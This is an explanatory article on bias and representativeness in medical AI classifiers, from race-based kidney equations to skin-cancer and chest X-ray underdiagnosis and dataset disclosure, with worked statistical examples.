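| 2009, patient recorded as Black | 20.8 |
| 2009, patient not recorded as Black | 17.9 |
| 2021, any patient | 19.2 |

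In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their eGFR is 20 or lower. The Black man, with identical blood results, would have had to wait until his kidneys got worse.

The term came from the research data behind the equation, in which measured kidney function was better, on average, in Black participants than in others with the same creatinine, age and sex. But race is a crude proxy for whatever caused that difference, and the equation applied the average difference to every Black patient. In 2021 a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended an equation without race. The US transplant network later began to credit Black patients with waiting time they had lost because of the old equation.

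Removing the race term was also a decision about which errors do more harm, because the new equation has errors too. Its developers compared both versions with direct measurements. The old one overestimated kidney function in Black patients by a median of 3.7 units and was nearly right for everyone else. The new one underestimates it in Black patients by 3.6 and overestimates it in others by 3.9. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, makes the estimates more accurate and narrows the difference between the groups.

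A classifier trained in 2020 to decide who should join the transplant list would have agreed very closely with the standard of the day if it had learned the race term. A classifier that ignored race would have scored lower for listing the 60-year-old man. A year later their scores would have swapped because the standard had changed, even though the models and the patients were the same.

### Pain that the standard grade missed

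The kidney equation was an explicit formula, so critics could point to the term they objected to. The standard grade for knee arthritis has a subtler fault. Radiologists grade X-rays from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, based mainly on bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), this led some to wonder whether the extra pain came from something outside the knee, such as stress.

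*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a 2021 test of this idea by Pierson and colleagues, who trained a neural network on knee X-rays labeled with the patient's reported pain instead of the radiologist's grade. A network trained on the grades could at best have reproduced them, including whatever the radiologists overlooked. The choice of label mattered here for the same reason it matters when a label records spending instead of illness.

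The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's scores for 43%. If Black patients' pain scores were 10 points worse on average, the gap would be 9.1 points among patients with the same standard grade and 5.7 points among patients with the same network score. Much of the pain that doctors could not explain therefore seems to have had a visible source in the knee.

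A radiologist who measured the network's agreement with the standard grade would have counted this as error. Severity influences who is offered a knee replacement, so the disagreement may matter a good deal to patients. But the network predicts pain, and nobody has shown that surgery relieves the pain of the additional patients it would identify. It also does not identify which features in the X-ray explain the pain. It would be useful to check whether its scores track pain among Black patients alone, because a network that only recognised race from the image could narrow the racial gap without finding any damage.

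### Judging a departure

When a system departs from a guideline, a reviewer should first ask what supports the departure. Doctors' past decisions are weak support, since a model can learn a hospital's habits as easily as its good judgement. Direct measurements of kidney function and patients' reports of pain are better, because they don't depend on those decisions.

Even outcome data can mislead, as the death records behind the pneumonia project's asthma rule did. The evidence has to be about what would happen to patients if doctors followed the system's advice. For a new treatment decision, getting that evidence will often require a trial.

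The reviewer also needs a reason that someone can dispute. If the reason is that the patient's tumour lies against a major vessel, a colleague can check the scan. The kidney task force could state its objection to the race term in a sentence. The knee network's score comes with no such reason, which is a good argument for using the score to prompt a second examination but not for discarding it. A language model's written reason may not be what drove its answer, so the reviewer should judge only whether the reason supports the answer.

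Who should review a departure depends on how many patients it affects. A doctor can approve an exception for one patient. If a system departs from the same recommendation for hundreds of patients, each doctor may see only one or two cases, too few to tell whether the patients did better. Those departures should be reviewed by a group that includes specialists in the disease, has access to the outcomes and has no stake in selling the system. The group would need a record of each departure, with the edition of the guideline, the grade of the recommendation and the finding that prompted the departure. Liévin and colleagues collected part of this information by having AMIE and the doctors state after every visit whether they had deliberately departed from a guideline, and how.

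## What makes training data representative of the patients a classifier will meet?

The doctor who received the sepsis alert also wanted to know whether the developers had trained the model on patients like the 70-year-old man in front of her. Developers often answer such questions by calling their data "representative". *Artificial intelligence in trauma care* (Bignami, Berdini and Bellini, 2026) defines representativeness as the extent to which training data reflect the diversity of real patients and clinical settings, which can mean several things.

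Representative training data might contain groups of patients in the same proportions as the target population, the patients on whom the classifier will be used. It might contain enough cases from every relevant group, or cover the scanners, hospitals and stages of disease that affect accuracy. Suppose that a region's hospitals use two makes of scanner, 10% of their patients have a disease, and 5% of both the ill and the healthy patients belong to a minority group. The table compares three invented datasets.

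| Dataset | Same proportions? | Ill patients from the minority | Both scanners? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patients chosen at random across the region | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| 4,000 patients from across the region, half from the minority | No | 200 | Yes |
| 40,000 patients from one hospital with one make of scanner | Yes | 200 | No |

The number of cases needed depends on how precise the estimate must be. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, calculate that estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points requires 139 ill patients from a group. The first dataset has five ill patients from the minority group. If a classifier caught three of them, its true sensitivity in that group could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 88%.

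A developer can express the mismatch in proportions as a single number:

D = ½ Σ |share of group g in the dataset − share of group g in the target population|

D is 0 for the first and third datasets and 0.45 for the second, meaning that 45% of the second dataset's patients would have to be replaced to match the region. The second dataset is still the only one that could be used to measure how well a classifier works for the minority on both scanners, even though it is the worst of the three by D.

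Developers also need to compare their data with the population the classifier will be used on. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, point out that people who struggle to get health care are missing from datasets built on hospital records. Such a dataset could closely match a hospital's current patients and still be poor training data for a classifier used in a screening programme that invites everyone in the area.

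### How training and target populations differ

Let x stand for a patient's findings and y for whether the patient has the disease. Then p(x) is how common those findings are, p(y) is how common the disease is, and p(y | x) is the chance of disease in a patient with those findings. A classifier estimates p(y | x).

Sometimes only the mix of patients differs, so p(x) changes and p(y | x) does not. A new hospital may have more elderly patients, for example, but a 75-year-old with a given set of findings has the same chance of disease there as at the training hospital.

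The frequency of disease, p(y), can also differ while p(x | y) stays the same, which means that ill patients look alike in both places but there are more of them in one. Sensitivity and specificity then stay the same, but positive predictive value changes:

PPV = sensitivity × p(ill) / [sensitivity × p(ill) + (1 − specificity) × p(not ill)]

The classifier in the earlier example has 90% sensitivity and specificity. At a hospital where 10% of patients are ill, 50% of its alarms are correct, but at one where 1% are ill, only about 8% are. A doctor who learned to trust its alarms at the first hospital would be wrong to trust them as much at the second.

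A developer who knows how common the disease is at both hospitals can correct the predicted probabilities. The odds of disease are 1 to 9 at the first hospital and 1 to 99 at the second, so the developer divides each patient's predicted odds by 11. A predicted risk of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, becomes odds of 1 to 11, a risk of about 8%.

However, the frequency of disease is rarely the only thing that changes between settings. A specialist clinic sees more of a disease than a family doctor does, and often sees it at a later stage, when it is easier to detect. A classifier trained at the clinic could therefore have a lower sensitivity in the family doctor's office, which would put its positive predictive value there below the 8% calculated from the formula.

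The hardest difference to handle is a change in the relation between findings and disease, where p(y | x) changes for reasons other than the frequency of disease. In the pneumonia project, asthma was associated with a low risk of death because hospitals treated asthma patients immediately. At a hospital that treated them more slowly, the same record would indicate a higher risk. Differences in labeling can also change p(y | x). Mount Sinai counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, and a hospital with a stricter rule would label some of the same images negative.

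Whether training data is representative also depends on the equipment used to examine patients. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, distinguish changes in a hospital's patients from changes in its instruments. If a new laboratory machine gives readings 10% higher than the old one, the same patient has a different input x, and the relation the classifier learned no longer holds. The relation can also differ between patients on the same ward. Alderman and colleagues give the example of pulse oximeters, clips that measure blood oxygen through the skin and overestimate it in people with darker skin, so the same reading can come from a sicker patient.

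### Correcting the mix by reweighting

If only the mix of patients differs, developers can correct for it by counting some training patients more heavily than others. The weight for a patient with findings x is the density of such patients in the target population divided by their density in the training data:

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_train(x)

Let e(x) be the classifier's error rate for patients with findings x. Then

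Σ p_train(x) w(x) e(x) = Σ p_target(x) e(x)

because p_train(x) cancels out. The weighted error in the training population is therefore the error to expect in the target population.

In the second invented dataset, the minority makes up half of the patients but only 5% of the region's, so each of its members gets a weight of 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. Everyone else gets 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. Suppose a classifier's sensitivity is 90% for the majority and 60% for the minority. Its unweighted sensitivity on this dataset is 75%, and its weighted sensitivity is

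(0.5 × 1.9 × 90%) + (0.5 × 0.1 × 60%) = 88.5%

which is what the region's hospitals would see.

If disease is more or less common in the training data than among the patients a classifier will meet, the weights need to depend on the label y. To make data with 10% ill patients resemble a ward with 1%, a developer would give each ill patient a weight of 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.1 and each healthy one 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1.

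Reweighting old patient records cannot correct for a change in how findings relate to disease, because it alters how much each record counts but not the outcome recorded for the patient. To correct for that change, the developer needs labelled cases from the target population.

Weights also cannot make up for patients who are absent from the training data. If the data include no pregnant women, p_train(x) is zero for them, so calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero, and there are no records to count more heavily. Most classifiers will still produce a risk for a pregnant woman by extrapolating from other patients, unless the developers have built in a check for unfamiliar cases like COMPOSER's.

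Having very few minority patients is only slightly better than having none. Suppose 10 of 10,000 training patients belong to a minority that makes up 5% of the target population. Each of the 10 gets a weight of 50, so together they represent 500 people, and one wrong label among them counts as 50. The 10,000 weighted records are then equivalent to only about 2,900 records drawn from the target population, by the usual approximation (Σw)² / Σw².

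Wrong proportions are therefore the easiest fault to correct, though a developer may not want to correct them during training. A weight of 0.1 makes an error on a minority patient count a nineteenth as much in training as an error on anyone else. It can make sense to use the weights to estimate overall accuracy but train without them.

### What an overall figure can hide

The figure of 88.5% is a correct answer to the question of how many ill patients the classifier will catch. It is also easy to misread:

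| | Ill patients | Caught | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 950 | 855 | 90% |
| Minority | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 885 | 88.5% |

The classifier misses four in ten ill patients from the minority and one in ten from the majority, but its overall sensitivity is only 1.5 points below its sensitivity for the majority.

Walston and colleagues give a formula for the lowest sensitivity that an overall figure S could conceal in a group whose share of the patients is q:

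S_min = 1 − (1 − S) / q

It assumes that every missed case belongs to that group. With S at 88.5% and q at 5%, the result is below zero, so the true minimum is zero. The classifier missed 115 cases, and only 50 ill patients belong to the minority, so it could have missed all 50.

The researchers apply this to Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial program for reading chest X-rays, whose sensitivity averaged 84% across 27 studies. Women made up 47% of the patients on average, so the program's sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. It could be zero for a group that made up 14% of patients, as Asian patients typically did in the datasets that recorded race or ethnicity.

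These are limits rather than estimates, and would be reached only if the program made no mistakes on anyone else. For sensitivity, q should be the group's share of the ill patients. Walston and colleagues use its share of all patients, which is the same only if the disease is equally common in every group. Still, the formula shows how little an overall figure guarantees for a small group.

The remedy is to measure the classifier's performance in each group separately, which requires many patients. If 10% of those tested have tuberculosis, finding 139 men and 139 women with the disease means testing about 2,800 people. Walston and colleagues estimate that 14 of 21 datasets used to test commercial tuberculosis software may be too small to compare men with women.

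### Where training patients come from

In *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020) examined which US states supplied the patient data used to train diagnostic AI. They found 74 suitable studies published from 2015 to 2019, and could identify the location of at least one group of patients in 56. California appeared in 22 of these studies, Massachusetts in 15 and New York in 14. Texas appeared in one, and 34 states, including Florida, appeared in none. According to Stanford HAI, 71% of the studies used data from at least one of the three leading states, and about 60% used data only from those states, where about a fifth of Americans live.

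Kaushal and colleagues argue that geography matters because diet, income, pollution and other influences on health vary by region. Their survey counted studies, not patients, and did not test whether classifiers were less accurate in states missing from the training data. A patient's state is a rough proxy for the factors that affect accuracy. A classifier that detects bone fractures may work equally well in Boston and rural Alabama if the X-ray machines are similar, but the accuracy of one that predicts hospital readmission probably depends on local services.

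*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (2026) covers 209,772 patients worldwide in 171 studies of AI in real clinical use. Of the patient groups with a known location, 28.7% came from China and 18.9% from the United States. High-income and upper-middle-income countries supplied 95.1%, and low-income countries supplied none. Within China and the United States, the patients came mostly from affluent areas.

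Public collections of skin photographs also have too few skin type labels for anyone to tell how representative they are. Dermatologists commonly describe skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types based on how easily skin burns and tans. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* reports that only 2.1% of images in the datasets researchers checked had a skin type label. *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets* (2024) examined 54 public datasets and also found that skin type was often missing.

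The situation had improved little by 2026, when *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* identified 35 public datasets, three of which included skin tone. Over 70% of the contributors were in North America, Europe or Oceania. Datasets derived from one archive, ISIC, appeared in more than half of the reviews the paper covered. Tests that seem to confirm each other may therefore share some photographs, and a group missing from the archive would be missing from all of those tests.

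### What manufacturers disclose about their test patients

A doctor choosing or using a commercial product usually has to rely on the manufacturer's public documents. Three recent reviews counted what the FDA's summaries of authorised devices contain. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers whether they report accuracy by group. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers whether they describe the patients. Windecker and colleagues looked for subgroup information on devices that had a clinical study.

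| Review | Devices | Sex | Age | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 cleared by July 2023 | 7.1% | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| Windecker and colleagues | 505 with a clinical study, listed by August 2024 | 28.7% | 23.2% | Not counted |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168 authorised in 2024 | 43.5% | Not given | 15.5% |

The rows differ partly because the reviews counted different things. Windecker and colleagues also excluded from these percentages the 398 devices whose summaries reported no clinical study. Of all 903 devices on the FDA's list, only 16% had information on the patients' sex.

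Disclosure seems to be improving. Almarie and colleagues compare their 15.5% disclosure rate for race or ethnicity with 3.6% in an earlier review of devices authorised from 1995 to 2023. Lin and colleagues found that 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 had results for separate demographic groups, compared with 19.3% of those cleared since.

Published studies are more informative than the FDA's summaries, but mainly about sex. Walston and colleagues examined 545 studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products:

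| | Studies that gave the number of patients in each group | Studies that also gave accuracy for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 of 453 | 59 |
| Age | 79 of 545 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 of 545 | 8 |

The first row excludes studies of breast, prostate and other sex-specific examinations. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report accuracy by group, and manufacturer-funded studies were no better or worse than the rest.

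Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues' *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) has the largest count, covering every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. The researchers could link only 34 devices to a registered trial, though they may have missed some because they relied on links in the FDA's own summaries. Nine of those trials reported results for any subgroup, with five doing so for sex, four for age, three for race or ethnicity and none for language. Almost none of the trials included children, and 5 of the 12 heart trials excluded pregnant women.

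Documents outside the United States can disclose just as little. Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, read the package inserts of 20 radiology products approved in Japan. No insert gave the age, sex and nationality or ethnicity of the patients in the test of the software alone, and 16 gave only the number of cases.

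Patients may have been representative even if the public documents don't describe them, and manufacturers may have given regulators details that those documents omit. These surveys also mostly concern test patients. Information about training patients, which the sepsis doctor wanted, can be even harder to find. HMP Global Learning Network reports that a study of 24 FDA-authorised devices for dementia found no information about the training or validation data for 12 of them.

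### What a dataset description should contain

Alderman and colleagues' paper sets out the STANDING Together recommendations, the most detailed attempt so far to say what people should disclose about a health dataset. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, including patients, doctors, computer scientists and regulators. There are 29 recommendations. Eighteen are for the people who assemble a dataset, and ask them to describe it in terms that others can check:

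| Subject | What the description should state |
|---|---|
| Origin | Where, when and why the data were collected, and how patients were selected |
| Groups | Who is in the data, which expected groups are missing, and why |
| Personal details | Whether patients reported their own ethnicity and other details, and how many entries are "unknown" or "other" |
| Missing values | How many there are, whether some groups have more, and how anyone filled the gaps |
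| Measurement | Which devices were used, and whether they are less accurate for some groups |
| Labels | Who or what assigned them, and whether they stand in for something else, as when cost stands in for need |
| Changes over time | New tests, treatments, equipment or kinds of patient |
| Limits on use | Purposes for which the data are unsuitable or not permitted |

The researchers who worked with the pneumonia records could have learned from a description like this what a heart rate of zero meant. Instead, they had to work it out from a strangely flat curve.

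The other 11 recommendations are for people who use a dataset to build or test a classifier. They should decide in advance which groups might be at risk of worse results, based on medical research and advice from specialists and from patients with relevant experience. They should then report accuracy and its uncertainty for each group, and search the results for other groups for which the classifier does badly. If they cannot calculate accuracy for a group because it is absent from the dataset, they should say so. For the sepsis model, the groups might include people with dementia, since confusion is a warning sign of acute illness but may be normal for them.

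The recommendations set no minimum number of patients and no acceptable difference in accuracy. Alderman and colleagues describe them as prompts for inquiry, not a checklist, and leave regulators and funders to decide whether to make them compulsory. This flexibility makes them usable in any country and for any disease. A developer could follow all 29 and still release a classifier that works badly for some patients, but a hospital would be able to find that out.

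Online voting removed none of the draft recommendations, since an item would be dropped only if at least 75% of voters wanted to exclude it. The number of voters fell from 194 in the first round to 71 in the third, which concerned a single late proposal. The 26 participants in the final meeting applied a stricter rule, keeping an item only if it had 70% support. They removed three items and added one.

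### Privacy, missing records and coarse categories

Some details that make a description useful can also identify patients. A record of a 93-year-old woman with a rare disease and an uncommon native language may identify her even without her name. Alderman and colleagues note that revealing someone's sexual orientation could lead to imprisonment or execution in some countries. When there is such a risk, they suggest publishing totals for each group instead of details for each patient. Researchers can use totals to check each group's share of the data, but they can't calculate a classifier's accuracy for each group from totals alone.

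Federated learning avoids some of this difficulty by sending the model to each hospital for training, so patients' records never leave the building. Bignami and colleagues recommend it for trauma care, where the data come mainly from large specialist centres. It could bring in smaller hospitals that can't share records, though only if they have the staff and computers to take part. Bignami and colleagues also mention artificial records that imitate the statistics of real ones. These can protect privacy, but a program has no basis for generating realistic records for a group of patients missing from its training data.

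Ethnicity is often missing from the records. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* (2025) reports that 84% of 390 clinical AI studies gave no breakdown by ethnicity, compared with 44% of the American studies among them. If ethnicity is missing for only 20% of patients and a group makes up 5% of the rest, the group's true share of the dataset could still be anything from 4% to 24%. The patients with no recorded ethnicity are also unlikely to be a random sample, since they may include more people who were too ill to answer questions or did not speak the staff's language.

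Recorded entries can also be wrong, particularly if a clerk guessed a patient's ethnicity instead of asking. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (2025) proposes that medical AI software carry a label stating how the race and ethnicity data were collected or, if the developers don't know, that they cannot vouch for the data's quality.

Broad categories can hide the patients a doctor is asking about. "Asian" covers people from dozens of countries, and "other" may combine several small groups with little in common. Merging groups can provide enough patients to analyse, but a classifier could work well for one part of a merged group and badly for another, and the average would hide the difference, as the 88.5% did.

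Age categories can mislead too. For medical devices, the FDA counts patients as paediatric until they turn 22. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (2026) found 116 AI devices whose intended patients included some under 22, but 74 of them were labelled for people aged 18 or over. The other 42, just 4.4% of the devices examined, were labelled for younger patients. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Pediatric AI devices remain rare, face longer FDA review* (2026) adds that nearly 60% of the statements describing what a device is for don't mention patients' ages, so a children's doctor may be unable to tell whether a device is meant for her patients.

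Dividing patients into finer categories quickly leaves too few in each. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations. With 139 ill patients in each, a test would need 5,560 ill patients, or 55,600 people if 10% have the disease, and more if they are spread unevenly across the combinations. Including two makes of scanner would double these numbers. Few evaluators can collect that much data, so most have to choose the combinations that matter most for the disease, ideally before they see the results.

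## What happens to patients whom the training data left out or mislabelled?

When a dataset contains few patients from some group, researchers have to measure how well a classifier works for them, using test cases with reliable labels. A doctor cannot infer its performance from the small number of patients alone, since a disease may look much the same in everyone.

### Skin cancer on dark skin

*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first public set of skin photographs that covers a range of skin tones and has a biopsy result for every growth. It contains 656 photographs from Stanford's clinics, including 208 of light skin (Fitzpatrick types I and II) and 207 of dark skin (types V and VI). For each growth on dark skin, the researchers looked for one on light skin with the same diagnosis,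 in a patient of the same sex and a similar age. The two groups had 49 and 48 cancers.

The researchers tested ModelDerm and DeepDerm, which were also in the skin cancer audit, and a third classifier named after its training dataset, HAM 10000. They then fine-tuned DeepDerm and HAM 10000, which means they trained them further, on the new photographs. They could not fine-tune ModelDerm because it was available only as an online service. The table gives the AUCs.

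| Classifier | Original test data | Light skin | Dark skin | Light skin, retrained | Dark skin, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | – | – |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

DeepDerm did no better than random guessing on dark skin. At its usual threshold, it caught 69% of the cancers on light skin (about 34 of 49) and 23% of those on dark skin (about 11 of 48). ModelDerm caught 41% on light skin and 12% on dark skin. The third classifier classified most growths as benign regardless of skin tone. Each group had fewer than 50 cancers, so the AUCs are imprecise, but differences in sensitivity this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

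Much of the drop from the original results was unrelated to skin tone, because all three classifiers also did far worse on light skin. The new set includes uncommon diseases, and doctors had found every growth in it suspicious enough to biopsy. When Daneshjou and colleagues left out the uncommon diseases, AUCs rose to between 0.64 and 0.74. ModelDerm's gap between light and dark skin disappeared, but the gaps for the other two classifiers remained. ModelDerm was trained on White and Asian patients, and the other two mostly on White patients.

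Patients can be missing from the training data because of their disease as well as their skin type. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review, describes a 2019 competition in which the best algorithm's accuracy, averaged over the diagnoses, fell from 82.0% on familiar images to 58.8% on a more varied set. Diagnoses absent from the training data were particularly difficult.

Retraining closed the gap between skin tones and improved results for both groups. This is good evidence that the classifiers had lacked suitable examples, although the gain might be smaller elsewhere because the photographs all came from the same clinics. In an earlier version of the study, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), the team tried to close DeepDerm's gap without new photographs, using three training methods designed to keep a classifier accurate across different groups of images. AUCs on dark skin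 stayed between 0.45 and 0.50. The test put these methods at a slight disadvantage, because the old training images had no skin type labels and the researchers had to use each image's source as a substitute.

Daneshjou and colleagues also asked three dermatologists to judge the photographs without seeing the biopsy results. By majority vote, they recognised 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% of those on dark skin. Many developers use such judgements as training labels. A classifier trained on them would learn to call some cancers on dark skin benign, no matter how many photographs of dark skin the developers collected.

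### Missed disease on chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, looked for a similar pattern in 707,626 X-rays of 129,819 patients from a Boston hospital, Stanford Hospital and the NIH. They trained neural networks on each collection and on all three together. One of the labels was "no finding", meaning that the radiologist's report mentioned none of the listed diseases. The researchers defined a group's underdiagnosis rate as

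P(classifier outputs "no finding" | the record shows a disease, patient belongs to the group).

If a hospital used the classifier to decide whose X-ray a doctor reads first, these patients would go to the back of the queue.

In the Boston data, which also recorded race and insurance, the classifier missed disease more often in women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and those with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. The rate was often even higher for patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. The Stanford data and the combined data showed the same pattern for women and young people. In the NIH data, however, the classifier missed disease most often in men and in people over 80. That result is uncertain because the estimate for people over 80 rests on very few images, and the NIH's hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is studying.

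Women supplied 48% of the Boston images, so a shortage of women in the data cannot explain why the classifier missed more of their illnesses.

### Was the training data really at fault?

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that the study's method could not separate bias in the classifiers from differences between the groups. Their first point is that disease is more common in some groups than in others. In the Stanford data, 7% to 9% of X-rays from women over 40 were labelled "no finding", depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% for women under 40. A classifier that learns this difference will be more likely to predict "no finding" for younger women, and if the same threshold applies to everyone, it will miss more of the younger women who are ill.

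Invented numbers show what this does to different measures of error:

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients whom the classifier misses | 30 of 100 (30%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| Healthy patients whom it clears | 810 of 900 (90%) | 280 of 400 (70%) |
| "No finding" results that are wrong | 30 of 840 (4%) | 60 of 340 (18%) |

The invented classifier is three times as likely to miss disease in an ill young patient as in an ill older one, yet its "no finding" result is more likely to be correct for the young. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the same reversal in their data. They also found that the groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms, and took this as a sign of selective underdiagnosis. But the invented classifier shows that pattern too, and only because disease is more common in one group than in the other.

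Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that a group is worse off if a classifier misses more of its ill members, even if this happens because fewer of its members are ill. That is a fair point about harm, but the remedy depends on the cause. A developer can address differences in disease frequency by reweighting the training data or adjusting the threshold. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues are wary of separate thresholds for each group, partly because small groups provide too few cases to set one accurately.

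Bernhardt and colleagues' second point is that the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports, may be wrong. Suppose that 100 Black patients in the test data are ill, but their doctors recorded 20 of them as healthy. A classifier that reproduces the records gets a perfect score despite missing 20 ill patients, while one that finds all 100 seems to raise 20 false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari's team had split each collection at random into training and test images, so any such errors would be in both parts. The test could therefore make a fair classifier look biased or hide real bias.

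### Telling the causes apart

*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023), by a partly overlapping team, sorts the possible causes into three types. The table adds the remedy for each. The remedy for wrong labels comes from Bernhardt and colleagues.

| What differs between groups | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| How common the disease is in the data | Some racial groups have less access to skin clinics, so the clinics' records misstate how often they have cancer | Reweight or resample the data, or stop the model from using group membership |
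| What the disease looks like | One region refers patients for ultrasound later, when the disease is more advanced | Usually only better data |
| How people label it | Doctors overlook the disease more often in one group | Label the cases again |

Some differences between groups of patients are real, and a classifier ought to use them. Alzheimer's disease is more common in old age, so a model that reads brain scans should take signs of age into account. Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether a difference would remain in a setting free of bias. The link between age and Alzheimer's would remain, but one caused by poor access to clinics would disappear.

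They also argue that analysing the dataset alone cannot establish which cause is at work, because several explanations can fit the same records equally well. Identifying the cause also requires knowledge of how patients reached the hospital and how staff examined and labelled them.

Daneshjou and colleagues built some of that knowledge into their study's design. They matched patients by diagnosis, age and sex, so disease frequency is unlikely to explain the gap between skin tones. Dermatologists rated the quality of the images and found no significant difference between the two groups, and biopsies avoided the errors of diagnosis by eye. The matching was imperfect, since the researchers sometimes had to match patients with similar diagnoses rather than the same one. Cameras may also capture signs such as redness less well on dark skin.

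Another way is to change one suspected cause and see whether the gap shrinks. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that correcting for differences in how X-rays were taken reduced underdiagnosis bias. This suggests that these differences partly caused the bias, and collecting data from more patients might not have fixed that.

Learning curves, which plot a model's error against the number of training cases, may also help. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) bases a measure of bias called AEquity on them. If a group's error is still falling as developers add cases from that group, more cases should help. If the error has levelled off well above that of other groups, the problem is more likely to lie in the labels or images.

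### Race in an X-ray

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that withholding a patient's race from a classifier, which developers might do to treat groups equally, does not keep the information out. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for chest and other X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists generally believe that nobody can tell a patient's race from such images.

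The researchers tried to find out what the networks were using by testing one candidate at a time:

- Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the recorded diseases reached at most 0.61.
- A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65.
- Black patients' bones are denser on average, but removing the brightest parts of the image, where bone appears, left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95.
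- One ninth of the image was usually enough for a prediction almost as good as one from the whole.

Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single make of equipment could still recognise race. But it is still unclear how, since the acquisition study found that the way staff take an X-ray affects how well a network recognises race. The finding also may not extend to every kind of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart but predicted race much less accurately, apparently by using other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

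A network that can recognise race doesn't necessarily use it to diagnose disease, and Gichoya and colleagues say that the ability is not itself the problem. The danger is that if doctors underdiagnosed Black patients in the training records, the network can learn to do the same, and the radiologist checking its output can't see this happening.

### Corrections that failed at the next hospital

Several training methods are designed to prevent this. Some give more weight to groups with few cases or many errors. Others add a second network to predict the patient's group from the classifier's internal numbers, and train the classifier to make that prediction fail. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether such corrections still work at hospitals that did not supply the training data.

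They trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, one for each combination of four labels (no finding, fluid around the lung, collapsed lung and enlarged heart), four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starting points. For each network, they measured the gap between two groups in the rate of missed disease. They also measured how accurately a simple model could recover a patient's group from the network's internal numbers.

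With ordinary training, the networks had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Networks that held more information about a patient's group tended to have larger gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five cases that Yang and colleagues report in detail. The corrections worked on new images from Boston. Networks with ordinary training missed enlarged hearts 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in the other, and the best corrections closed this gap with almost no loss of AUC.

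The researchers then ran the networks on X-rays from Stanford, the NIH, Spain, Vietnam and a further public collection. Networks with a high AUC in Boston also tended to have a high AUC elsewhere, but small gaps between patient groups carried over less consistently. In five of the 16 combinations of label and grouping, the networks with the smallest gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. The relation was weakly positive in three more combinations and stronger in the other eight. For fluid around the lung, the gaps between age groups in Boston correlated almost perfectly with those elsewhere.

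When a classifier is used at a new hospital, its error rate can rise more for one group of patients than for another. One network trained at Stanford missed disease about equally often in men and women there. In Boston, its rate of missed disease rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, leaving a gap of about 3 points.

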